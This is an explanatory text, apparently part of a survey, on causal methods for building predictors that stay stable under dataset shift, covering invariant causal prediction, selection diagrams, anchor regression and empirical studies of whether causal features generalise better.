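The constraints in the last two sections apply to features that a network learns. In medical records and similar tables, the inputs are already meaningful variables, such as age, drugs and test results, and an engineer may be able to draw their causal graph. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, ask the engineer to mark the arrows that may change between domains. The engineer can then use the graph to find which predictors stay the same however those arrows change.

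### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) explains that this pattern was real, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and often sent them to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers did not consider them safe for patients and used logistic regression instead.

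To illustrate the reversal, suppose that 20% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients die without intensive care, and that intensive care cuts these risks to 6% and 4%. If 90% of asthmatics but 10% of the others receive it, 7.4% of asthmatics and 9.4% of the others die. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk for asthmatics, so using it to decide admissions would send them home.

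*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, draws the misleading path as asthma → intensive care → death. It marks the first arrow because admission policy can change. If the records show who received intensive care, conditioning on it blocks the path. A doctor deciding whom to admit can then enter "no intensive care" and get the correct risks of 20% and 10%.

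Caruana's second explanation for the pattern is that asthmatics often seek care sooner. This path bypasses intensive care, so conditioning on intensive care does not block it. Whether to mark the path as unstable depends on whether asthmatics at the new hospital also come in early.

### How different shifts become marked arrows

Take a variable V with two causes, X and W:

V = c + aX + bW + noise

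If the whole mechanism can change, the engineer marks both arrows into V. If only the strength a can change, the engineer marks only X → V. If only the mean c can change, the engineer adds the domain to the graph as another cause of V and marks the arrow from the domain to V. For a variable with no causes, the engineer adds a node that represents its mechanism and marks the arrow from that node to the variable.

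In nonlinear models, the strength of X → V is the natural direct effect of X on V. This is the average change in V when X goes from x to x′ while V's other causes keep the values they have when X = x.

A mark allows a change of any size and doesn't show what kind of change it is, so a shift in the mean is marked the same way as a change in the effect of the added domain variable.

A predictor P(Y | features) is stable if the mechanism that produces Y is stable and no active path to Y contains a marked arrow. A path is active if the features do not block it. The theorem in *A Unifying Causal Framework* covers only paths that start from the features, but its proof requires the condition to hold for all paths. If the condition applied only to paths from the features, a model with no features would count as stable under covariate shift, even though the overall frequency of Y changes when its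 causes become more or less common.

### What conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals remove

Subbaswamy and colleagues sort stable predictors into three levels, according to how precisely they can remove a marked arrow. The equations below put invented numbers on the graph they use to illustrate the levels:

Y = V + U + noise with variance 1
X = λY + U
Z = X + Y + noise with variance 4

Y could be the severity of an infection, V a known risk factor, X the dose of a drug and Z a later blood test. U is an unrecorded chronic illness with variance 3, which raises both severity and dose. Doctors at different hospitals react differently to severity, so λ varies and the arrow Y → X is marked.

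At the first level, the engineer can only choose which features to condition on. The marked arrow influences X, and Z depends on X, so the engineer must exclude both. That leaves V, which predicts Y with an expected squared error of 3 + 1 = 4. The model can't use the blood test, even though the arrow Y → Z never changes.

The second level uses an intervention, written do(X), which treats X as if someone had set it by hand. This deletes every arrow into X:

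P(Y | V, Z, do(X)) ∝ P(Y | V) · P(Z | X, Y)

The formula uses each patient's recorded dose, so nobody has to change it. It contains no factor for how doctors choose X, so λ has no influence. Z − X now measures Y with an error variance of 4, the same as V, and averaging Z − X with V halves the error variance to 2. But the intervention has also deleted the stable arrow U → X.

A counterfactual, the third level, can remove the marked arrow and leave the others in place. The dose the same patient would have received at zero severity is X(Y = 0) = X − λY = U. Knowing U, the model can predict Y from V + U with an error variance of 1, and adding the blood test lowers this to 0.8.

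| Level | Predictor | Arrows removed | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | P(Y given V) | All those linking X and Z to Y | 4 |
| Intervening | P(Y given V, Z, do(X)) | Y → X and U → X | 2 |
| Counterfactual | P(Y given V, Z, X(Y = 0)) | Y → X | 0.8 |

The last row shows how much the information would help, but an engineer could not compute this feature, because subtracting λY requires the new hospital's λ and Y itself, which the model is supposed to predict. Practical methods at this level instead subtract the effect of a recorded variable or replace a mechanism during training.

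The levels are nested because every stable predictor obtained by conditioning can also be written as an intervention, and every one obtained by intervening can also be written as a counterfactual. A problem with no stable subset of features may therefore still have a stable predictor at the interventional or counterfactual level. Methods that learn a representation, such as IRM, fall outside this scheme because their features are not variables in the graph.

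### Conditioning: invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) works at the first level and needs several domains instead of a graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, test every subset of the features for whether its relation to the label is the same in every domain. In the linear version, the regression coefficients and the error variance must both match. ICP then returns only the features that appear in every subset that passes. If only {smoking, age} and {smoking, income} pass, it returns smoking.

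ICP's guarantee comes from taking the intersection of all the subsets that pass its test. The full set of direct causes should pass, and if it does, the intersection can contain only direct causes. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every returned feature is a direct cause.

ICP requires the label's mechanism to stay the same across domains, and its basic version also assumes that the label and the features have no hidden common cause. The earlier regression example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* breaks the first condition because the noise in Y has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. With enough data, ICP would reject every subset in that example, including the correct one. With only one domain, even the empty subset passes, so ICP returns no features.

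ICP looks for causes, which are not always the best stable features. Other methods at this level search for the most predictive invariant subset of features, which may include effects of the label. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the cancer form an invariant subset. Adding a symptom that skin tone does not affect keeps the subset invariant and may improve the predictions considerably.

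ICP's guarantee also does not ensure accuracy in a new domain. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found that the causes estimated by ICP and by PC, another causal discovery algorithm, predicted no better than a broad selection of likely causes.

### Intervening: selection diagrams and graph surgery

Methods at the second level usually start from a selection diagram, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced in 2011. It is a causal graph with an extra node S pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between domains. A variable without an S node is assumed to have the same mechanism in every domain. An S node marks a variable's whole mechanism, whereas a marked arrow can single out one cause.

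A quantity is transportable if the diagram and the available data determine its value in the target domain. Suppose X causes Y with no hidden common cause. One hospital shares the target's mechanism for Y, and another shares its mechanism for X. The target distribution then follows from the two:

P_target(x, y) = P₂(x) · P₁(y | x)

Each hospital supplies one factor, though neither resembles the target as a whole. A stable predictor is the simplest case because it transfers without adjustment.

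Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use selection diagrams to find stable interventional predictors. In their example, a model diagnoses lung cancer T from chest pain C and aspirin use A. Smoking, which is not recorded, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing policy varies, so S points to A. Conditioning on A or C opens the path T ← smoking → A ← S, which leaves no stable subset except the empty one. Intervening on A gives

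P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without it report pain. With aspirin, these rates fall to 60% and 5%. Under any prescribing policy, the formula gives a patient in pain a 31% chance of cancer without aspirin and a 57% chance with it, because pain that persists despite a painkiller is a stronger sign of cancer.

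Graph surgery lists the variables that S points to and searches over interventions on them. For each candidate, it uses the existing ID algorithm to check whether the training data determine the result. It then returns the candidate with the lowest loss on held-out training data. The method is complete, meaning it fails only if no stable predictor of this kind exists. It also solves strictly more problems than choosing a subset of features.

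Graph surgery can handle a change in the label's mechanism by intervening on the label as well. In the earlier prevalence example, this amounts to treating both labels as equally common, so the predicted chance of disease for a patient with the sign is 90% at any prevalence. This prediction is stable but far too high where the disease is rare.

Subbaswamy and colleagues got mixed results when they used a guessed graph to predict hourly bicycle rentals in an unseen season from the weather. Graph surgery had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests, but the highest in two others. In one of those two, its squared error was 54.8, against 47.7 for ordinary regression. The method that searched for an invariant subset did worse than ordinary regression in five of the eight tests and was never clearly better.

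### Counterfactuals: normalising a measurement

*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) removes the effects of recorded variables from a measurement. Meningitis can lower blood pressure, and so can beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for heart disease. Smoking is again an unrecorded cause of both meningitis and the prescription. If a patient has a reading of 95 and the drug lowers blood pressure by 20, the model uses 115, the reading the patient would have had without the drug.

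The subtraction removes the drug's effect on blood pressure. That effect is stable, but removing it closes the path that runs from blood pressure through the drug to smoking and contains the unstable arrow. This works only if drug use is recorded and the drug's effect is the same in every domain. Subbaswamy and Saria also assume that effects are additive, so the drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount in patients with and without meningitis.

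They tested the method on hospital records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis. They made the training data misleading by discarding most treated patients who did not have sepsis. Normalisation lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, from 0.45 to 0.38 on similarly biased data, but raised it from 0.24 to 0.30 on unbiased data. In a simulation, they added errors to the counterfactual values. When the errors were large, the normalised model did worse in the new domain than a model that used the unstable features.

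*A Unifying Causal Framework* uses the third level differently, by replacing a mechanism during training. Its sepsis model was trained on 278,947 emergency visits. The marked arrow ran from sepsis to the decision to order a lactate test. At the first level, the model excluded the test. At the second, it weighted each patient by 1/P(decision | sepsis, age, sex) to simulate a hospital that orders tests at random. At the third, training alternated between finding the ordering policy that most increased the model's loss and retraining the model under that policy.

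Across 100 simulated policies, the third-level model had the lowest worst-case squared error, though only slightly below that of the second-level model. It did worse than the second-level model on log loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues expected the ranking to depend on the loss, because the worst policy for one loss may not be the worst for another. They simulated the policies by reweighting patients according to their own graph, so the test could not reveal an error in that graph.

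### Partial transportability

Transport can fail even when every mechanism in the target also appears in some training domain. In the two-hospital example, suppose X and Y have a hidden common cause. P₁(y | x) then mixes the effect of X on Y with an association that depends on how the first hospital determines X. The product formula no longer holds, and more data from the same hospitals would not help.

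Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, instead compute the highest error a model could have in any target that fits the causal diagram and the training data. If X and Y are binary, each example belongs to one of four types: its label is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. The training data limit how common each type can be, and some of these limits also apply to the target because it shares mechanisms with the training domains. A linear programme then finds the mixture of types with the highest error. For images, neural networks model the unknown mechanisms, and a gradient-based search looks for the highest error.

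In their two-domain example with a hidden common cause, a classifier that predicts the opposite of X is wrong about 10% of the time in one training domain and 6% in the other. Their neural search put the classifier's worst-case error at 18%, but the diagram allows an error of at least 72%. According to their equations, 72% of examples in the first domain have X = 1 and Y = 0, and all of these could be of the type whose label is always 0. They could all have X = 0 in the target domain, where 86% of examples have that value. The classifier would then predict 1 for all of them and be wrong each time. The search seems to have stopped well short of the maximum, which is a serious problem for a method meant to provide guarantees.

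Bounds are still useful for features that the marked-arrow rule rejects. In another example from Jalaldoust and colleagues, a feature Z copies the label 90% of the time and otherwise copies W, whose mechanism can change. An active path with a marked arrow runs through W, so Z is not a stable predictor. But predicting the label from Z is wrong at most 10% of the time, while predicting it from its causes is wrong 20% of the time in every domain.

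They also applied the search to coloured digits, with a diagram in which the mechanism for colour can change. The worst-case error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for GroupDRO and 65% for IRM. Their training method, causal robust optimisation, repeatedly generates the worst domain for the current model and retrains on all the domains generated so far. The first domain linked green to label 1, and the next linked red to it. A model trained on both had to ignore colour, and its worst-case error fell to about 25%, the lowest possible. The comparison is not like for like, because the other methods did not have the diagram.

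*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) refines the idea by deriving tight bounds on P(Y | X) for a case where one training domain differs from the target in X and the other in Y. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) extends partial transportability to the effects of actions, and counts a probability as partially transportable only if its bounds are narrower than 0 to 1.

### When the data or the graph fall short

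An engineer can always estimate a first-level predictor, because it is an ordinary conditional distribution. Hidden common causes can make a second-level predictor impossible to compute from the training data. Third-level predictors use counterfactuals, which usually also require assumptions about the form of the equations, such as additive effects. Even an experiment cannot always check these assumptions, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Subbaswamy and colleagues left a complete algorithm for the third level as an open problem.

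All three levels also depend on the graph being correct, and it is easy to miss an arrow. In the aspirin example, doctors prescribe aspirin for heart disease, which can itself cause chest pain, but the graph has no arrow from heart disease to chest pain. If heart disease were unrecorded, patients on aspirin would have more chest pain for a reason unrelated to cancer, and how much more would depend on the prescribing policy. P(C | T, A) would then vary between hospitals, and so would the supposedly stable predictor.

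Algorithms can learn part of a graph from data, but several graphs usually fit the data equally well. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest looking for a predictor that is stable in all of them. If none exists, the engineer can fit a separate predictor for each graph, but would need data from a new domain to choose among the predictors.

Kostin and colleagues calculated how much labelled target data this choice requires in linear regression. If there is plenty of training data and the inputs have not changed too much, an algorithm can use n target examples to identify the best candidate when that candidate's expected squared error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(number of candidates)/n. They also proved that no algorithm can do this reliably when the gap is much smaller.

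## When keeping only stable features pays

A stable predictor ignores unstable features, which may still carry useful information in the new domain. A causal graph with marked arrows shows which relations can change but not by how much. The size of the change determines whether leaving out the unstable features lowers or raises the error.

### One cause and one unstable effect

The trade-off is easy to calculate for a label with one cause and one effect:

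X₁ = noise
Y = X₁ + noise
X₂ = λY + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. The strength λ is 1 in training but can change, so X₁ is the only stable feature. Predicting Y as X₁ leaves the noise in Y unexplained, so the expected squared error is 1 at any λ.

In training, X₁ and X₂ each measure Y with an error variance of 1. ERM therefore weights them equally and predicts (X₁ + X₂)/2. In a domain with a different λ, this full predictor has an error of

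[(1 − λ)² + (2 − λ)² + 1] / 4

It beats the stable predictor when λ is between about 0.38 and 2.62. The last column of the table gives 1/(1 + λ²), the lowest possible error for someone who knows the new λ.

| λ in the new domain | X₁ only | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | Best with λ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
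| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

At λ = −1, X₂ is as informative as it was in training, but the full predictor gives it a weight with the wrong sign.

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove general versions of these patterns for linear models with Gaussian noise. A stable predictor has the same error in every domain. The best stable predictor's error equals the lowest possible error when the unstable effects are zero, and exceeds it most when an unstable effect is very strong.

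An engineer who cares about average error needs some idea of how much λ varies. If λ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s across future domains, the full predictor's average error is 0.5 + s²/2, which is below 1 as long as s is below 1. A compromise does better than either extreme. With weight b on X₂ and 1 − b on X₁, the average error is

(1 − b)² + b²(1 + 2s²)

which is lowest at b = 1/(2 + 2s²). At s = 1, the stable and full predictors both average 1, while a weight of 1/4 on X₂ averages 0.75. Some positive weight on X₂ beats a weight of zero at any s, provided that λ really does average 1. The argument for dropping X₂ completely is therefore about the worst case. At λ = −1, the compromise has an error of 1.875, almost twice that of the stable predictor.

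Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same conflict in a simulation with a slightly different graph. They drew the unstable effect for 1,000 domains at a time from a normal distribution centred on its training value. The full predictor had the lower average error when the standard deviation was below 3.1, but its worst-case error was higher at every standard deviation they tried. They also tested an algorithm that starts from the stable features and adds unstable ones back, one at a time, as long as each lowers the average error. Its worst-case error was as bad as the full predictor's until the standard deviation reached 3.3.

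### Bicycle rentals by season

Subbaswamy and colleagues ran a test on real data, using 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals and weather over two years. They trained on one season and predicted the square root of the number of rentals in the other three, then repeated this for each season with 100 random splits. They compared two random forest models. One used temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity. The other used only humidity and wind speed, which a search for an invariant subset had selected.

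| Squared error | All features | Stable subset |
|---|---|---|
| Training season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, range | 105 | 35 |

The stable subset was worse on average but much more consistent. These figures also imply that its worst case was better. Squared errors cannot be negative, so a range of 105 means the full model's highest error was at least 105. The stable model's lowest error was at most its average of 58, so its highest was at most 93.

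The search for the stable subset used held-out data from all four seasons, including the target seasons. In a real application, the engineer would have to search without data from the target season and might choose a worse subset.

### Anchor regression for shifts of limited size

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets the engineer choose how large a shift to guard against. It deals with changes in means, as when one hospital's monitors read slightly higher than another's. The "anchor" is a recorded variable that drives these changes, such as the domain. The method takes the residuals, Y minus the prediction, and separates their average in each domain from their variation around that average. With all variables centred on their overall means, it minimises

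E[(residual − domain average)²] + γ · E[(domain average)²]

At γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ adds a penalty for predictions that are systematically too high in some domains and too low in others.

To see the effect, keep λ = 1 in the earlier example and add a constant m to X₂, with m = 1 in one training domain and m = −1 in another of equal size. If X₂ has weight b and X₁ has weight 1 − b, the domain averages are −b and b, and the objective is

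(1 − b)² + b² + γb²

The best weight is b = 1/(2 + γ). It also minimises the largest error over all shifts with |m| up to √γ, so γ = 4 protects against shifts up to twice as large as those in training.

| Predictor | Weight on X₂ | Error at m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, γ = 1 | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
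| Stable predictor, γ → ∞ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Subbaswamy and colleagues note that anchor regression becomes a stable predictor when the mean shifts are unbounded. When the shifts are bounded, the intermediate predictor can beat both extremes, as it does here at m = 2.

The guarantee covers only shifts in means that resemble those between the training domains. Anchor regression would not help with the changing λ in the first example, because every variable there has a mean of zero in every domain, so γ has no effect. The engineer also has to choose γ by judging what future shifts will be like, because the training data contain only past ones.

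### Causal features in 16 real datasets

An engineer rarely knows the size of a shift in advance, so Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt asked how often causal features are the better choice on real data. Their 2024 paper, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, covers 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Because all the data are tables with named variables, Nastl and Hardt could consult existing research on how each variable relates to the label.

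They sorted the features into overlapping sets. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences them. "Arguably causal" features include these and any others that plausibly influence the label, even if the label may also influence them. "Anti-causal" features are almost certainly effects of the label.

In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, education, sex, marital status and past smoking count as causal. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis often changes how people eat and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The sets differ greatly in size:

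| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each set, Nastl and Hardt tuned a wide range of models, from decision-tree ensembles to neural networks, and selected among them on held-out data from the training domains. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

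Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new domains in all 16 tasks, allowing for error bars. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the causal features came last. Causal features also did not make accuracy more consistent across domains. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from the training domains to the new ones with all features than with causal features. It fell less with causal features only for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the most common label.

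The small size of the causal sets partly explains this result. Five of 7,491 hospital variables can't describe a patient well, whatever their causal role, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The arguably causal set is a fairer comparison because it is more likely to contain all the recorded causes. In 15 tasks, its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set. Restricting the model to plausible causes therefore brought no clear gain in robustness, and usually little loss.

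In all five tasks that had anti-causal features (effects of the label), adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domains. On their own, the anti-causal features did no better than always predicting the same label, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains.

Methods that look for stable relations automatically did not do better. In the eight tasks with enough training domains for IRM, VREx and similar methods, these methods never improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. The PC algorithm found some in four of 14, but for unemployment it selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a consequence of unemployment than a cause.

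Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether errors in how they classified features could explain the results. They removed single features from the causal set, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost no subset clearly beat the full set. The exception was a task about predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, where removing the variable for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain. The skill almost certainly affects whether the answer is correct, so here a cause had an unstable relation to the label.

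They stress that their findings do not contradict the theory, under which a model using only the causes has the lowest worst-case error when all causes are recorded and the other variables can change arbitrarily. But they doubt that real tables meet these conditions. They also suggest that the full set may succeed because the domains are reweighted versions of each other, in which case the best classifier in one would be the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, as in covariate shift, but weights that depend on the label can change the best classifier, as in the earlier prevalence example.

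### Two explanations for the result

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the supposedly causal features were not stable. They looked at three datasets with especially large gaps between the causal and full feature sets, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the label changes between domains. Many of the largest changes were in features classified as causal or arguably causal. In the income task, the relation to the label changed a lot for place of birth and race, but little or not at all for many non-causal features.

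The likely reasons are wrong classifications and hidden causes. A mechanism is stable only given all of its inputs. If an unrecorded cause of income is associated with place of birth, and that association varies between states, the relation between place of birth and income will vary too. Machlanski and colleagues add that effects of the label can be stable across the domains in a study, and that a noisy record of a cause may predict worse than a clean record of an effect.

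They also simulated a label with the equation

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature and r stands for several non-causal ones. Training used s = 1. The full model did better when s stayed at 1, and the model with x alone did better when s changed to −1. For example, if x and r are independent and both bᵀr and the noise have variance 1, the causal model's squared error is 2 in either case, while the full model's rises from 1 to 5. Strictly, the equation makes r a cause of y whose effect reverses, so it is an odd model of a non-causal feature. But the trade-off is the same as in the example with X₁ and X₂.

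This reply and the original study largely agree about the data. Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt did not test features for stability before calling them causal. But Nastl and Hardt were testing what happens when people choose causes from expert knowledge, which is how an engineer would usually have to choose them. If experts regularly pick unstable features, the approach has a practical problem even if the theory is correct.

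The other explanation concerns a hidden variable U that influences both the inputs and the label and whose distribution differs between domains. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, argue that non-causal features help because they carry information about U. A small calculation shows how. Let

Y = X + U + noise
W = U + noise

where both noise terms have variance 1, and U has variance 1 and a mean of m, which is zero in training. W is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. A model with X alone has a squared error of 2 + m². Adding W/2, the best estimate of U in training, lowers the error to 1.5 + m²/4. At m = 2, the errors are 6 and 2.5. The non-causal feature improves accuracy in both domains and also makes the model less sensitive to the shift, which is the pattern Nastl and Hardt found.

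Reddy and colleagues support this with a formula for the information that a model's predictions carry about the label. The formula includes four terms for different kinds of shift. They state that these terms cancel when U influences both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X. The formula then reduces to the information that the features carry about the label within each domain, minus the part that the classifier fails to use. In the experiments of the accompanying paper, *When Shift Happens* (2025), the four terms summed to nearly zero in many settings.

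But the four terms do not always cancel exactly. By the standard rules for mutual information, they add up to I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ), the information the domain gives about the label before the features are known minus what it gives once they are known. If U affects the label almost entirely through the inputs, I(Y; E) can be large while I(Y; E | φ) is near zero.

Reddy and colleagues also compared the three feature sets directly. The table shows percentage accuracy in new domains. XGBoost is a method based on decision trees, and an MLP is a simple neural network.

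| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| MLP | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The causal set did worst with every method. But the arguably causal set slightly outperformed the full set with three of the five methods, so leaving out implausible causes can help a little. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since IRM and VREx trailed XGBoost by 12 to 14 points with the full set.

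### Accuracy on the line

Nastl and Hardt conclude that supporters of causal methods should provide real datasets on which these methods succeed. One response is that most existing benchmarks could not reveal such success. On many of them, models that are more accurate on held-out data from the training domains are also more accurate in the new domain. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line" because plotting one accuracy against the other gives a rising line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that such benchmarks lack the harmful changes in spurious correlation that they should test for.

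The example with X₁ and X₂ shows why. Compare three predictors that give different weights to the unstable feature X₂:

| Weight on X₂ | Error in training, λ = 1 | Error at λ = 0.8 | Error at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.88 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3.50 |

If the benchmark's test domain has λ = 0.8, the predictor that relies most on the unstable feature ranks first in both columns. A researcher would conclude that ERM is the most robust method. In a test domain with λ = −1, the ranking reverses.

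Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A related 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes the required shift as one in which the spurious correlation reverses in the new domain or becomes much weaker relative to noise. In the example, a weight of 1/2 on X₂ does harm once λ falls below 0.38, but a very small weight does harm only if λ is zero or negative. The coloured digits satisfy the condition because the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

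Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. This offers another reason why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found so little advantage over ERM on DomainBed. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend building better benchmarks by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

An overall correlation can also hide groups of examples with the opposite pattern. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) introduces OODSelect, a gradient-based search for such groups. On Terra Incognita, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.89 across the whole test location, but the search found up to 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.77. Bobcats in these photographs were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared,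 while the remaining photographs looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre and in daylight. On some benchmarks, the search found groups that make up more than half of the test set.

Terra Incognita is one of the datasets for which OoD-Bench estimated no correlation shift, so these photographs are a reason to be cautious about dataset-wide measures. But OODSelect is designed to find examples with a negative correlation, so the correlation of −0.77 shows that such a group exists without showing that spurious features cause most of the errors on this dataset.

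*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can also be enough to produce a negative correlation. A benchmark without accuracy on the line is therefore not necessarily a good test of robustness to spurious correlations.

A benchmark with mild shifts is misspecified if its purpose is to test whether a method removes spurious features. It may still be a realistic sample of the shifts that will occur in deployment, and if so, an engineer would be right to choose ERM. The case for a stable predictor is stronger where a correlation could plausibly reverse with serious consequences, as with the pneumonia patients whose asthma appeared to protect them.

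### Choosing with a few labelled examples

An engineer who can label a small amount of data from the new domain doesn't have to guess the size of the shift. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression example that has two causes and two effects:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
X₃ = Y + noise
X₄ = Y + noise

All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new domain, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an extra shift of size t, while the mechanism for X₄ stays the same. With plenty of training data, the candidate models have these squared errors:

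| Features | Error in the new domain | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ (the causes) | 1 | Yes |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 1/2 | Yes |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | No |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | No |

The full model is best for t below about 1.22 and the stable model with X₄ is best above that, so the model that uses only the causes is never best.

Methods without target data can fail badly in this example. Suppose there are two training domains that differ only in the mean of X₁. Invariant causal prediction then returns X₁ alone, and the error of a predictor that uses only X₁ has no upper limit. IRM, VREx and GroupDRO give the same result as the full model, because the training domains contain no evidence that X₃ is unstable.

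Under the conditions described earlier, n labelled target examples can identify the best candidate if its error is lower than the others' by roughly log(number of candidates)/n. At t = 3, the full model's error is 1.33 and the gap between it and the best stable model is 0.83, so a few examples should be enough. At t = 1.3, the gap is only 0.02, and the engineer would need about 40 times as many. A wrong choice would matter little in that case, since the two models are almost equally accurate.

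The obvious approach is to test every candidate on the target data and keep the best. In general, this may need a margin of about √(log(number of candidates)/n). With 16 candidates and 100 examples, that is 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the better rate, ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues reach the better rate with a procedure that splits the target data in half:

1. It fits a new model on the first half, using only target data, and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidate remains, it returns the new model.
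2. It uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, and discards those too far from the average. It repeats this step until the list stops changing, or returns the candidate closest to the average if none would remain.

The first step protects against "negative transfer", where using the old data gives a worse model than ignoring it. With high probability, the resulting model is not much worse than one trained on the target data alone, and it can be far better if a good candidate exists.

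Kostin and colleagues also show that, with two candidates and fewer than about 1/margin target examples, every algorithm has a substantial chance of an excess error of at least one-eighth of the margin on some problem of this kind. This holds even when one of the candidates is known to be stable. Whether the required amount of data must also grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates is an open question.

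Large shifts make the choice easier. In linear models where the shift adds to the variables, an unstable candidate's error almost always grows in proportion to t², while a stable candidate's error stays the same. A few examples can then rule out all the unstable candidates, even if the engineer starts with every possible subset and no causal knowledge. In simulations of the four-feature example, the procedure did well with four or eight target examples when the shift was small or large. At intermediate shifts, four examples were too few to eliminate the bad candidates, and the error was higher when there were more candidates. Causal knowledge was most useful at these shifts because it reduced the number of candidates.

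Finding the better of two stable models takes as much data after a large shift as after a small one, because the difference between their errors stays the same. In the table, that difference is 1/2 at any t.

Kostin and colleagues tested on physical data from the Causal Chamber project's light tunnel. The tunnel is a laboratory device with a controllable light source, polarising filters and sensors, and its causal graph is known from the physics. They predicted one sensor's reading from eight other variables and left out some of the tunnel's variables, which acted as hidden common causes. The three training domains had 10,000 measurements each, and the target domain came from an intervention that caused a strong shift.

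The model trained on all features from the pooled training domains had the highest error in the target domain, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. The new procedure reached a low error with few target examples, and as the number of examples grew, it outperformed simply picking the best candidate. However, its two cut-offs for discarding candidates came from a rule of thumb that worked well in practice but may not meet the conditions of the theorem.

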